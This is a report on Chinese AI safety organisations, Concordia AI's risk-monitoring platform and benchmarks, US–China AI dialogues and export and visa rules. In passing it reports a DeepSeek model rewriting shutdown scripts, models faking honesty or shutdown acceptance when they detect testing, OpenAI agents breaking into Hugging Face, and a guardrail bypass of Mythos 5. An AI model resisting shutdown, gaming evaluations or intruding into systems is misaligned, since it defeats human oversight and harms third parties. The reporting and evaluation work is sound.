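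The newsletter is probably Concordia AI's most widely used product abroad. Four regular issues came out between 10 September and 29 October. A typical item explains which body issued a Chinese document, what it contains and what to watch for next. Concordia AI also publishes the yearly report on Chinese safety research, which has had an interactive website since July 2026.

Other staff spend most of their time on meetings. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* describes the job of a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, which includes managing its relations with the United Nations, its part in the global AI summits and unofficial talks between experts. Concordia AI also hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main AI event. Speakers in 2026 included Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Maxwell (2026) reports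 in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October.

The newsletter gives foreigners a reason to talk to Concordia AI, and these foreign contacts make the organisation more useful to Chinese officials and companies. Concordia AI has also written risk frameworks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and with staff of Z.ai. The red lines in DeepSeek's policy come from the framework written with the laboratory. No other independent group in China has as clear a link to a company's release rules.

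### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI launched its monitoring platform in late 2025 and called it the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform was meant to fill a gap left by developers' own tests, which use different methods and are hard to compare, and by outside evaluations, most of which happen only once and so can't show a trend. Its first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

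The method starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do and produce a Capability Score. Others measure how well it refuses, resists manipulation or stays honest, and produce a Safety Score. The platform then gives the model a Risk Index for each area, which is high if the model is capable and its safeguards are weak.

The table shows some of the results from the first report. "Best score" means the highest score of any model.

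| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Correcting laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | GPT-5 scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
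| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways to bypass safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Only four models scored above 80 |

Results on the two tests of biology refusals depended heavily on the choice of questions. On one test, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, while only 15% did on the other. A third of models or slightly more did badly on both, but the threshold for doing badly was refusing fewer than half the questions on SciKnowEval and fewer than a fifth on SOSBench.

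The formula for the index matters as well, but the summary of the first report doesn't give it, so readers can't recompute a model's index from the published scores. As an invented example, suppose model A scores 90 for capability and 60 for safety, while model C scores 60 and 35. Their safety shortfalls, measured from 100, are 40 and 65. If the index multiplies capability by the shortfall as a fraction, A gets 90 × 0.40 = 36 and C gets 60 × 0.65 = 39, so C looks riskier. If the index averages capability and the shortfall, A gets 65 and C gets 62.5, so A looks riskier.

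Concordia AI also uses a comparison it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, which avoids this problem. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. A model B with 80 for capability and 70 for safety would drop out because A is more capable and less safe, but A and C would both stay. Most of the models on the real frontier were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but had similar safety scores.

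Over the year before the first report, the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This "cumulative maximum" can never fall, even if every new model is safer than the last, so it reflects the riskiest model to date more than the typical one. GPT and Claude models stayed at a low level of risk throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in the three areas of misuse. The index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in biological risks and for xAI's Grok in loss of control.

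The 50% rise for loss of control is the largest of the four and probably the least certain. Nobody can test directly whether people would lose control of a model, so Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign. A model that misstates its abilities or intentions is harder to supervise, but that is far from being impossible to stop.

Technical difficulty may be another reason, besides weak commercial incentives, that loss-of-control safety stagnated in early 2026 while misuse safeguards improved. A developer can raise a refusal score fairly easily by training the model on additional harmful requests. Honesty and acceptance of shutdown are harder to train, and a model that recognises that it is being tested can fake them.

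Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, and on 12 August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That would be a far larger increase than any in the first report. More capable models probably explain much of it, since hacking ability advanced greatly in the spring and summer of 2026. But new versions often use different tests or a different scale, and comparisons between versions are reliable only if the results are properly adjusted for such changes.

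The platform hasn't clearly changed a model yet. The indices for DeepSeek's models were already falling in some areas before the first report came out, so the report can't have caused those declines. It may have helped Concordia AI win DeepSeek's business a year later by showing that the organisation could run such tests. It also names the models, which CAICT mostly avoids, so customers can compare them before choosing one.

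### What Concordia AI may be unable to say

Concordia AI depends on officials and companies that could stop talking to it. Its forum takes place at a conference with strong political backing. Premier Li Qiang gave the conference's opening remarks in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Officials decide who takes part in such events, and companies decide whom they hire to test their models.

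So far this hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome results about companies. It reported that Hunyuan's biological risk was rising and that DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts, although DeepSeek was paying for the latter work. It also points out gaps in official documents. An issue of AI Safety in China noted that a government white paper on arms control warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but omitted other ways in which AI could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

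Noting a gap is still much milder than saying a ministry has failed. Lawfare reports that the Chinese state has censored articles in which writers urged it to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. If the state censors articles like these, an organisation in Beijing would take a serious risk by accusing the internet regulator of neglecting a catastrophic danger. Lawfare also describes the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan as one of the few prominent people in China to challenge AI surveillance.

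The platform's four risk areas also omit surveillance and censorship. This is weak evidence of self-censorship, because many AI safety groups in free countries focus on the same catastrophic risks and leave surveillance to human rights organisations. Concordia AI's summaries are good evidence of what Chinese documents contain, and its test results deserve the same trust as those of other careful evaluators. But when it doesn't criticise a policy, readers can infer almost nothing about whether its staff agree with that policy.

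### Translation

Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI policy depends on a small number of translators. They find documents worth reading, translate them accurately into English, and explain who wrote them and whether they are binding. AI models can now produce a first draft of a translation in minutes. A newcomer can probably contribute most by choosing documents and explaining their origin and legal status, because a scholar's draft law and a binding regulation may look much alike in English.

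80,000 Hours singles out three projects. DigiChina, at Stanford University, and CSET translate official documents, standards and white papers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding produces the third, the ChinAI newsletter. Its readers vote on what to translate, and they were "overwhelmingly in favor" of CAICT's 2025 safety report, which the newsletter then covered. Everyone gets the same content, but ChinAI asks those who can afford it to pay, partly to compensate contributors. Relying on its readers keeps the newsletter independent, but it also means that the choice of documents follows their interests.

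Translators also need agreed terms, above all for words like *anquan*, because a wrong term can damage a negotiation. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have produced a bilingual glossary of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists the glossary among the cooperative projects that survived the recent political freeze.

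Ding has pointed out that Chinese translators quickly pick up AI news from Western outlets, while the reverse seldom happens. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) gives a recent example. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. A day later AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat, published a faithful and admiring summary. No English-language outlet routinely covers speeches by Chinese AI scientists that quickly.

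Chinese experts usually know the Western debate on AI safety much better than Western experts know the Chinese one, probably for several reasons. Far more Chinese engineers read English than American engineers read Chinese. Chinese technology accounts compete for a large audience that wants news from Silicon Valley, whereas few people abroad will pay to read a 90-page report from a Chinese standards committee. Official Chinese is also difficult to read, even for people who speak the language well.

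Chinese translations aren't always complete, though. In 2023 the state-run Global Times translated an American essay in favour of scientific exchange with China without asking its author. ChinaFile's *The Global Times Translated My Op-Ed. Here’s What They Changed* (2023) describes the changes, most of which removed or softened criticism of China. The newspaper also cut all the links. Warnings about AI in general are probably altered less, since they don't criticise the Chinese government.

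Books take longer to translate and need more help. Native Mandarin speakers advised on the Chinese editions of physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which both introduce general readers to the problem of controlling advanced AI. Such advisers help publishers and authors get the technical ideas right. 80,000 Hours warns that full-time translation jobs specialising in AI safety and governance could be hard to find, and suggests looking at contract work as well.

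### Training and fellowships

A foreigner who wants to enter the field usually has to learn about China and AI safety in different places. For China, 80,000 Hours recommends scholarships at two colleges in Beijing, the Yenching Academy of Peking University and Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. Both teach mainly in English, so a student who wants to read Chinese policy documents will also need language training. For AI safety, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships and internships at research groups such as GovAI. Coefficient Giving, an American foundation until recently called Open Philanthropy, and the Center on Long-Term Risk also fund relevant study. Someone who is unsure can start with a short research project, which requires little commitment and produces work to show an employer.

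The Chinese think tanks with the most influence on policy recruit mainly from a few leading universities. 80,000 Hours thinks the strongest candidates have an undergraduate degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering and a postgraduate degree in public policy.

People have also entered the field by other routes. Kwan Yee Ng worked with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of international relations at Peking University, before joining Concordia AI. Tse came from banking. 80,000 Hours gives no figures for how many people find a job in the field after a fellowship. China has few independent posts, so many fellows probably end up at a university, at a company or abroad.

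### Where the money comes from

According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes points out that the available figures can't confirm this, because nobody has measured how much the independent groups receive.

Tsinghua's philanthropy institute and the research firm Yishan Data estimate that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023. Companies gave about 77% of this and individuals 22%. Scientific research of all kinds received 14.6 billion yuan. As an illustration, one-thousandth of that would give AI safety about $2 million a year, but the real share could be much smaller. The dominance of corporate donors may also hurt independent groups, because the companies most interested in AI are the ones whose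 models a safety group would want to criticise.

Outside China, a single grant can be many times larger. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that the American AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan writes that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies.

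Some foreign money already goes to work on China. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for grantmakers with a China background, and ChinaTalk expected it to fund more work on AI between the two countries. ChinaTalk also credits the foundation with creating CSET, which produced some of the translations described above. Most new grants will probably go to organisations outside China, because the Overseas NGO Law makes it hard to fund those inside. A Chinese institute might also hesitate to take funding that rises and falls with the share price of American AI companies.

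Customers are the remaining possible source of funding. Corvino notes that commercial safety providers need companies willing to pay, and until 2026 there were few signs of any. DeepSeek's contract with Concordia AI and the outside evaluations in Tencent's system card suggest that a market is starting to form. If new rules make third-party tests routine, fees could soon support more independent evaluators than Chinese philanthropy does. These evaluators would have a conflict of interest, because they would have to report bad results about the companies that pay them. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings, like Concordia AI's, only partly solves this, because the client can still hire a different evaluator next time.

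## Dialogues and official talks with foreign counterparts

Talks between governments are called track 1, and talks between experts without official authority are called track 2. In track 1.5, officials and outsiders meet, but the officials don't commit their governments to anything. On 25 August 2026, for example, Chinese officials and think tanks met the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing for the third round of a track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. The agenda included AI and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

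Track 2 agreements are not binding, and they reach a government only if a participant passes them on, perhaps by writing an internal report, briefing former colleagues in a ministry or later advising the official delegation. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy describes the purpose of such dialogues as building "expert consensus that can eventually support official talks". The centre has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years.

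Governments also use unofficial visitors to send messages. In October 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two Americans, Asia Society co-chair John Thornton and columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should discuss AI rules that could apply worldwide. The state news agency Xinhua published his remarks within hours in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), so he was probably addressing the US government as much as his guests.

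### CnAISDA

When Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, China had no equivalent body to meet with them. CnAISDA, the network that now has this role, appeared in February 2025. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024 at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed it in response to comments by Max Tegmark. After the Party plenum in July called for AI safety supervision, several groups seemed to compete for the role. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September Zeng Yi showed a UN audience a slide with a name very close to CnAISDA's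 current Chinese name, but no official announcement came for months.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which belongs to the industry ministry. CCID is a surprising member because it works mainly for industry associations and military suppliers and has done little on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or represent industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

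Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both there, and so are three of the four people whom Singer and colleagues describe as its main builders. They call them policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who use their positions and contacts to get an idea adopted:

- Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
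- Xue Lan advises the State Council and was the main drafter of a Chinese paper that describes AI safety as a global public good.
- Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. CnAISDA's website doesn't mention her, but she announced in an English-language newspaper that it was China's equivalent of a safety institute.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction from AI.

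CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests models itself. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, an order its Chinese name reverses.

At the launch, CnAISDA proposed that the UN be the main forum for AI governance, and that safety institutes share methods and set early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. It also wanted countries to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. That is in tension with Chinese companies' practice of publishing model weights. Fu defended this practice in the same newspaper article but accepted that open models may be easier to misuse.

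Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but it isn't clear which ministry provided it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the planning commission. The ambiguity probably suits Beijing because it lets CnAISDA discuss existential risk abroad without committing the government. A foreign institute couldn't be sure that an agreement with CnAISDA bound anyone.

Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. Premier Li Qiang spoke there about AI risks, but his main proposal was a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Since then CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Tsinghua centres have mostly published tests and held meetings under their own names. The two governments' announcements about their 2026 talks don't mention CnAISDA. It may be more active in private, but Singer and colleagues expected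 most of its influence to come through its members, and so far they seem to have been right.

### Scientists' dialogues and international reports

Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and foreign scientists agree on joint statements. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. At the Beijing meeting they agreed on the five red lines described earlier.

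The red lines are the best example of a track 2 idea with a visible effect in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory took them up before it helped write the framework that DeepSeek's release policy refers to, which has its own red lines. The idea took 33 months to get from a scientists' meeting into a company's rules, and didn't depend on any agreement between governments. These references show that the idea was available when DeepSeek needed one, but they don't prove that the company would have chosen looser rules without the dialogues.

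Chinese experts have also helped write reports meant for all governments. Zeng sat on the advisory panel of the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was a writer on both editions. Chinese policy analysts have begun to cite the report. In May 2026, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that foreign scholars link to the Ministry of State Security, used it as evidence that AI abilities were advancing quickly. Concordia AI's newsletter summarised the essay in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

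The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities that more than 100 participants from several countries helped draw up. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua helped plan the conference behind it. The Consensus aims to identify research that rivals would gain from sharing, which makes it more practical than a general appeal for cooperation.

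The same few people appear in nearly all these projects. Their seniority gives them access to Chinese leaders, but their signatures on a statement are weak evidence of what the wider Chinese AI community thinks, and even weaker evidence of what the army or the security ministry thinks.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in July 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, presumably excluding China, and notes that most are in the Global South. China presents the organisation to them as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

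It is too early to say whether the organisation will do much for safety. Many of its members are likely to use Chinese open-weight models, so shared tests and training could help them do so more safely. But some members see safety rules mainly as a threat. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that such measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The United States opposes any global AI governance, so the organisation is unlikely to bring it together with China, the other country with the most capable models.

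The two governments had agreed in May to hold AI talks, two months before the launch. That timing doesn't support the claim by some Chinese commentators that the Trump administration sought the talks because Beijing had won so many partners.

### The official US–China record

American and Chinese officials held their first talks dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That may be slightly unfair to the Chinese side, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator among the supporting agencies. It attributes the difference to the two governments' aims, as China treated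 the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a national security matter.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first concrete result, though it probably required little change from either country, since neither had announced any plan to automate that decision. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

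Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official US-China talks on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry gave no details of the agenda when it announced the agreement. On 19 May a spokesman said only that two leading AI powers needed to work together, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

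The talks finally took place in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of wider trade consultations. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

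ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use this term, which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue". The difference matters little in itself, but it suggests that the two governments may report even simple points from a summit differently.

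Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House also didn't define an "incident". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position leaves room for a hotline but not for the worldwide rules Wang Yi called for a month later.

Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the next round, in Shenzhen, would cover a direct channel for alerts and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the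 AI dialogue held a separate session there.

The main AI result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. After returning to the United States, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chooses its own target during a battle that a general has ordered would break the broad version but might comply with the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

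### Concordia AI's visits to American companies

Experts also held talks while the governments negotiated. According to Maxwell, Concordia AI briefed OpenAI's staff in October 2026, met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

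Kwan Yee Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down its development of advanced AI if the United States did too, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. A group in Beijing can answer the second question from experience but can't speak for the government on the first, and the foreign ministry had publicly dismissed a slowdown in September. Such a visit is probably most useful for correcting false beliefs. An American engineer who thinks no Chinese company tests for loss of control has one more reason to race, and DeepSeek's assessment would be good evidence against that belief.

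Nobody has reported a change in an American company's policy after the visits. The political climate was also difficult. In November the United States and nine allies signed a pact to protect their AI supply chains from China, and American officials discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

### What Chinese experts propose

Concordia AI's newsletter collected several proposals, most of them modest, that Chinese scholars published around the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which both countries clearly face the same risk. One of Xiao's examples is an AI malfunction that looks to the other country like a deliberate attack.

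Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says exchanges must be reciprocal and limited to high-risk subjects, and that global governance must include developing countries. Cai rejects any arrangement that would bring China "passively" into an American review system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to turn the nuclear agreement into detailed rules and extend it to Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the hardest to persuade.

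The table compares the main proposals with what the two governments had announced by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Supporters | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | Agreed in September; no public definition of an incident |
| Exchanges on how to test models | Xiao, Cai | On Bessent's agenda for November; no published result |
| Joint or parallel exercises for AI emergencies | Xiao | None announced |
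| Red lines for AI in nuclear command systems | Sun, Cai | Only the general principle of 2024 |
| Shared terms and risk categories | Xiao | None announced by the governments |

The hardest disagreement is probably over open weights, which undercut Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Cai warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. The two governments can exchange testing methods without settling this disagreement, but they can hardly stop dangerous models from spreading until they settle it.

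### Whether talks work

American critics of dialogue mainly argue that Beijing uses talks to learn about American technology and policy, and that it won't keep promises that become inconvenient. Former officials who defend dialogue reply that Washington learns from the talks too.

Both sides have a point about information, because they are talking about different kinds. American companies have the more capable models, so a detailed technical exchange would probably teach China more. Americans have more to learn about politics, such as who in Beijing takes loss of control seriously and which ministry could act on it. The Geneva meeting probably favoured China, since technical experts tend to reveal more than diplomats do. The remedy is for both countries to send similar kinds of delegates and discuss only methods that are safe to share, such as ways to warn each other that an AI agent has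 escaped without explaining how to build one.

China's record of keeping its promises to the United States is mixed. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking. The security firm FireEye later recorded fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Chinese leaders have also suspended talks to punish Washington. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China halted nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi still agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons four months later, so the two governments can reach narrow agreements despite wider disputes.

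Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the agreements on human control, because nobody outside a military can inspect its command software. The agreements may still help officers who want to argue against giving a machine more authority, but they are poor evidence that either country has changed its behaviour.

The incident channel is easier to judge, and whether it works will depend on the details. Public statements don't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also needs someone to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

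The governments still have to decide which AI incidents and discoveries to report to each other, as two cases from 2026 show. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a warning might have helped Chinese companies that store models on the site. The case of MiniMax's M4, which broke modern cryptographic schemes, is harder. Such a discovery could endanger communications everywhere, which is a strong reason to report it. But it would also be valuable to intelligence services, so both China and the United States would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

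Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. The United States has CAISI to test models. China has several capable testers under different ministries, and CnAISDA does not direct them. The talks have also run largely through Bessent and He, who mainly handle trade. This gets both leaders' attention, but it also makes it tempting to give up safety in exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips.

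Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and discussed AI even though the United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. This is mildly encouraging, but both leaders had other reasons to be in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies.

Success in the next year would be fairly easy to recognise. The two governments could publish a definition of an AI incident, name the offices responsible and hold a drill. Their testers could also run the same safety test on the same open-weight model and compare results. This would reveal little sensitive information, because both countries can already download the model. The strongest evidence of success would be a real warning that one country sent despite some disadvantage to itself and that the other acted on. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a definition of an incident would be more useful than another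 statement about human control.

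## Posts abroad and the laws that limit cross-border work

The American and Chinese governments are discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents, but both have made it harder for researchers to work across the border. Writing and publishing a paper together is still mostly legal. The restrictions mainly concern unpublished technology, certain employers and, increasingly, travel.

### Jobs outside China

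| Post | Examples of employers | Can a Chinese citizen take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a company | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Usually, with a work visa; some projects may need an export licence |
| Safety research at a university | Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford | Usually, after visa checks or security vetting |
| China analysis at a think tank | Carnegie Endowment, CSET, Asia Society | Usually, though some employers may hesitate |
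| Research on long-term risks | GovAI, Center on Long-Term Risk | Usually; nationality seldom matters |
| Government testing and policy | CAISI, AISI | Normally not |

Among the research posts, those at leading Western companies give the best access to unreleased models, while universities offer more freedom to publish.

China analysts read documents, interview people, brief officials and give evidence to lawmakers. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, engineers told Asia Society staff that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a US House committee that a shortage of computing power and capital holds back Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups.

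Groups focused on the long term study questions such as how two rivals could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. 80,000 Hours thinks citizenship is not usually important in jobs focused on coordination between China and the West, and that a mix of nationalities often helps. It is less confident about think tanks in Washington, where a Chinese analyst may face suspicion even if the job involves no secrets.

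The United States normally grants security clearances, which allow access to secret information, only to its own citizens. It also reserves most federal jobs for them, including most posts at CAISI. Britain's AISI hires under civil service nationality rules, which normally exclude Chinese citizens.

Ties to China can also count against Westerners. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, suggested that a long stay in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make a US security clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule someone out of some Western government jobs. Yet the Boren Awards, which pay for language study by future US federal employees, list China as a preferred destination.

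Much probably depends on the person's past employer. A former reporter for a foreign newspaper in Beijing faces fewer questions than someone who worked for a Chinese state institute or for a company under American trade restrictions, such as Z.ai. China has similar rules for its own public sector, where more than six months of study abroad can disqualify an applicant from some police posts.

### American visas and research money

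A presidential proclamation from May 2020 stops some Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The government has not published a full list of the institutions, so applicants may learn that the rule applies to them only when a consulate refuses their visa.

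US policy on students can also change within months. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

Most foreign researchers who take a permanent job in the United States need an H-1B work visa. Companies compete for a limited number each year, while universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 Trump began requiring a $100,000 payment for many new applicants living abroad, a rule initially set to last one year. A large AI company can afford the payment far more easily than a small safety nonprofit.

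Foreign employees with work visas can still be barred from using some technology. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, although permanent residents are exempt. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. The order followed a report from Amazon that researchers had bypassed Mythos 5's guardrails, according to RANE. The government had removed the controls by early July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD. A similar order covering a model still in development could prevent foreign safety staff from working on their own project.

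American researchers with federal grants face additional limits on working with Chinese partners. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special permission. A 2022 law excludes members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. These programmes, run by governments such as China's, recruit researchers and may require them to hand over unpublished work or hide their involvement.

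The Pentagon keeps its own list, under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, of foreign institutions it considers a risk to research. In August 2026 it told 30 universities to audit all their work with these institutions, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre, 深圳市商务发展促进中心. An audit doesn't itself forbid joint work, but a professor whose laboratory depends on Pentagon money may well decide that a joint paper isn't worth the trouble.

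### What a co-author can do under the Entity List

Exports of controlled technology to organisations on the US Entity List need a licence. The list includes Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and, since March 2025, the Beijing Academy of AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department postponed adding more than 100 other Chinese companies, the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心) reported.

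People often mistake the list for a ban on contact. It restricts the supply of goods, software and technology that fall under American export law, including some American products already in other countries. That law does not cover information that is already public, or basic research that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A co-author of someone at the Beijing academy can therefore:

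- plan experiments for a paper, write it together and publish it;
- use public code and published model weights;
- present the results at an open conference.

The co-author needs a licence to send the academy American AI chips or a company's secret code. The WIRED article *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* explains that the list limits business with these organisations, but that no rules cover academic publishing or conferences.

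AI safety researchers may lose the exemption for work they intend to publish if they decide that a result is too dangerous to release. Suppose two teams find a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon and decide not to publish the method. Sending the details to Beijing, which was legal while they planned to publish, may now be illegal without a licence. Researchers who work on dangerous subjects should therefore get legal advice before they share unpublished results.

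### British vetting

Britain vets many foreign postgraduates through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese students have needed this approval since September 2020 to study AI and other subjects with possible uses in advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of the United States, the European Union, Japan and several other countries are exempt. Since 2021 the scheme has also covered many foreign researchers who come to work in these subjects.

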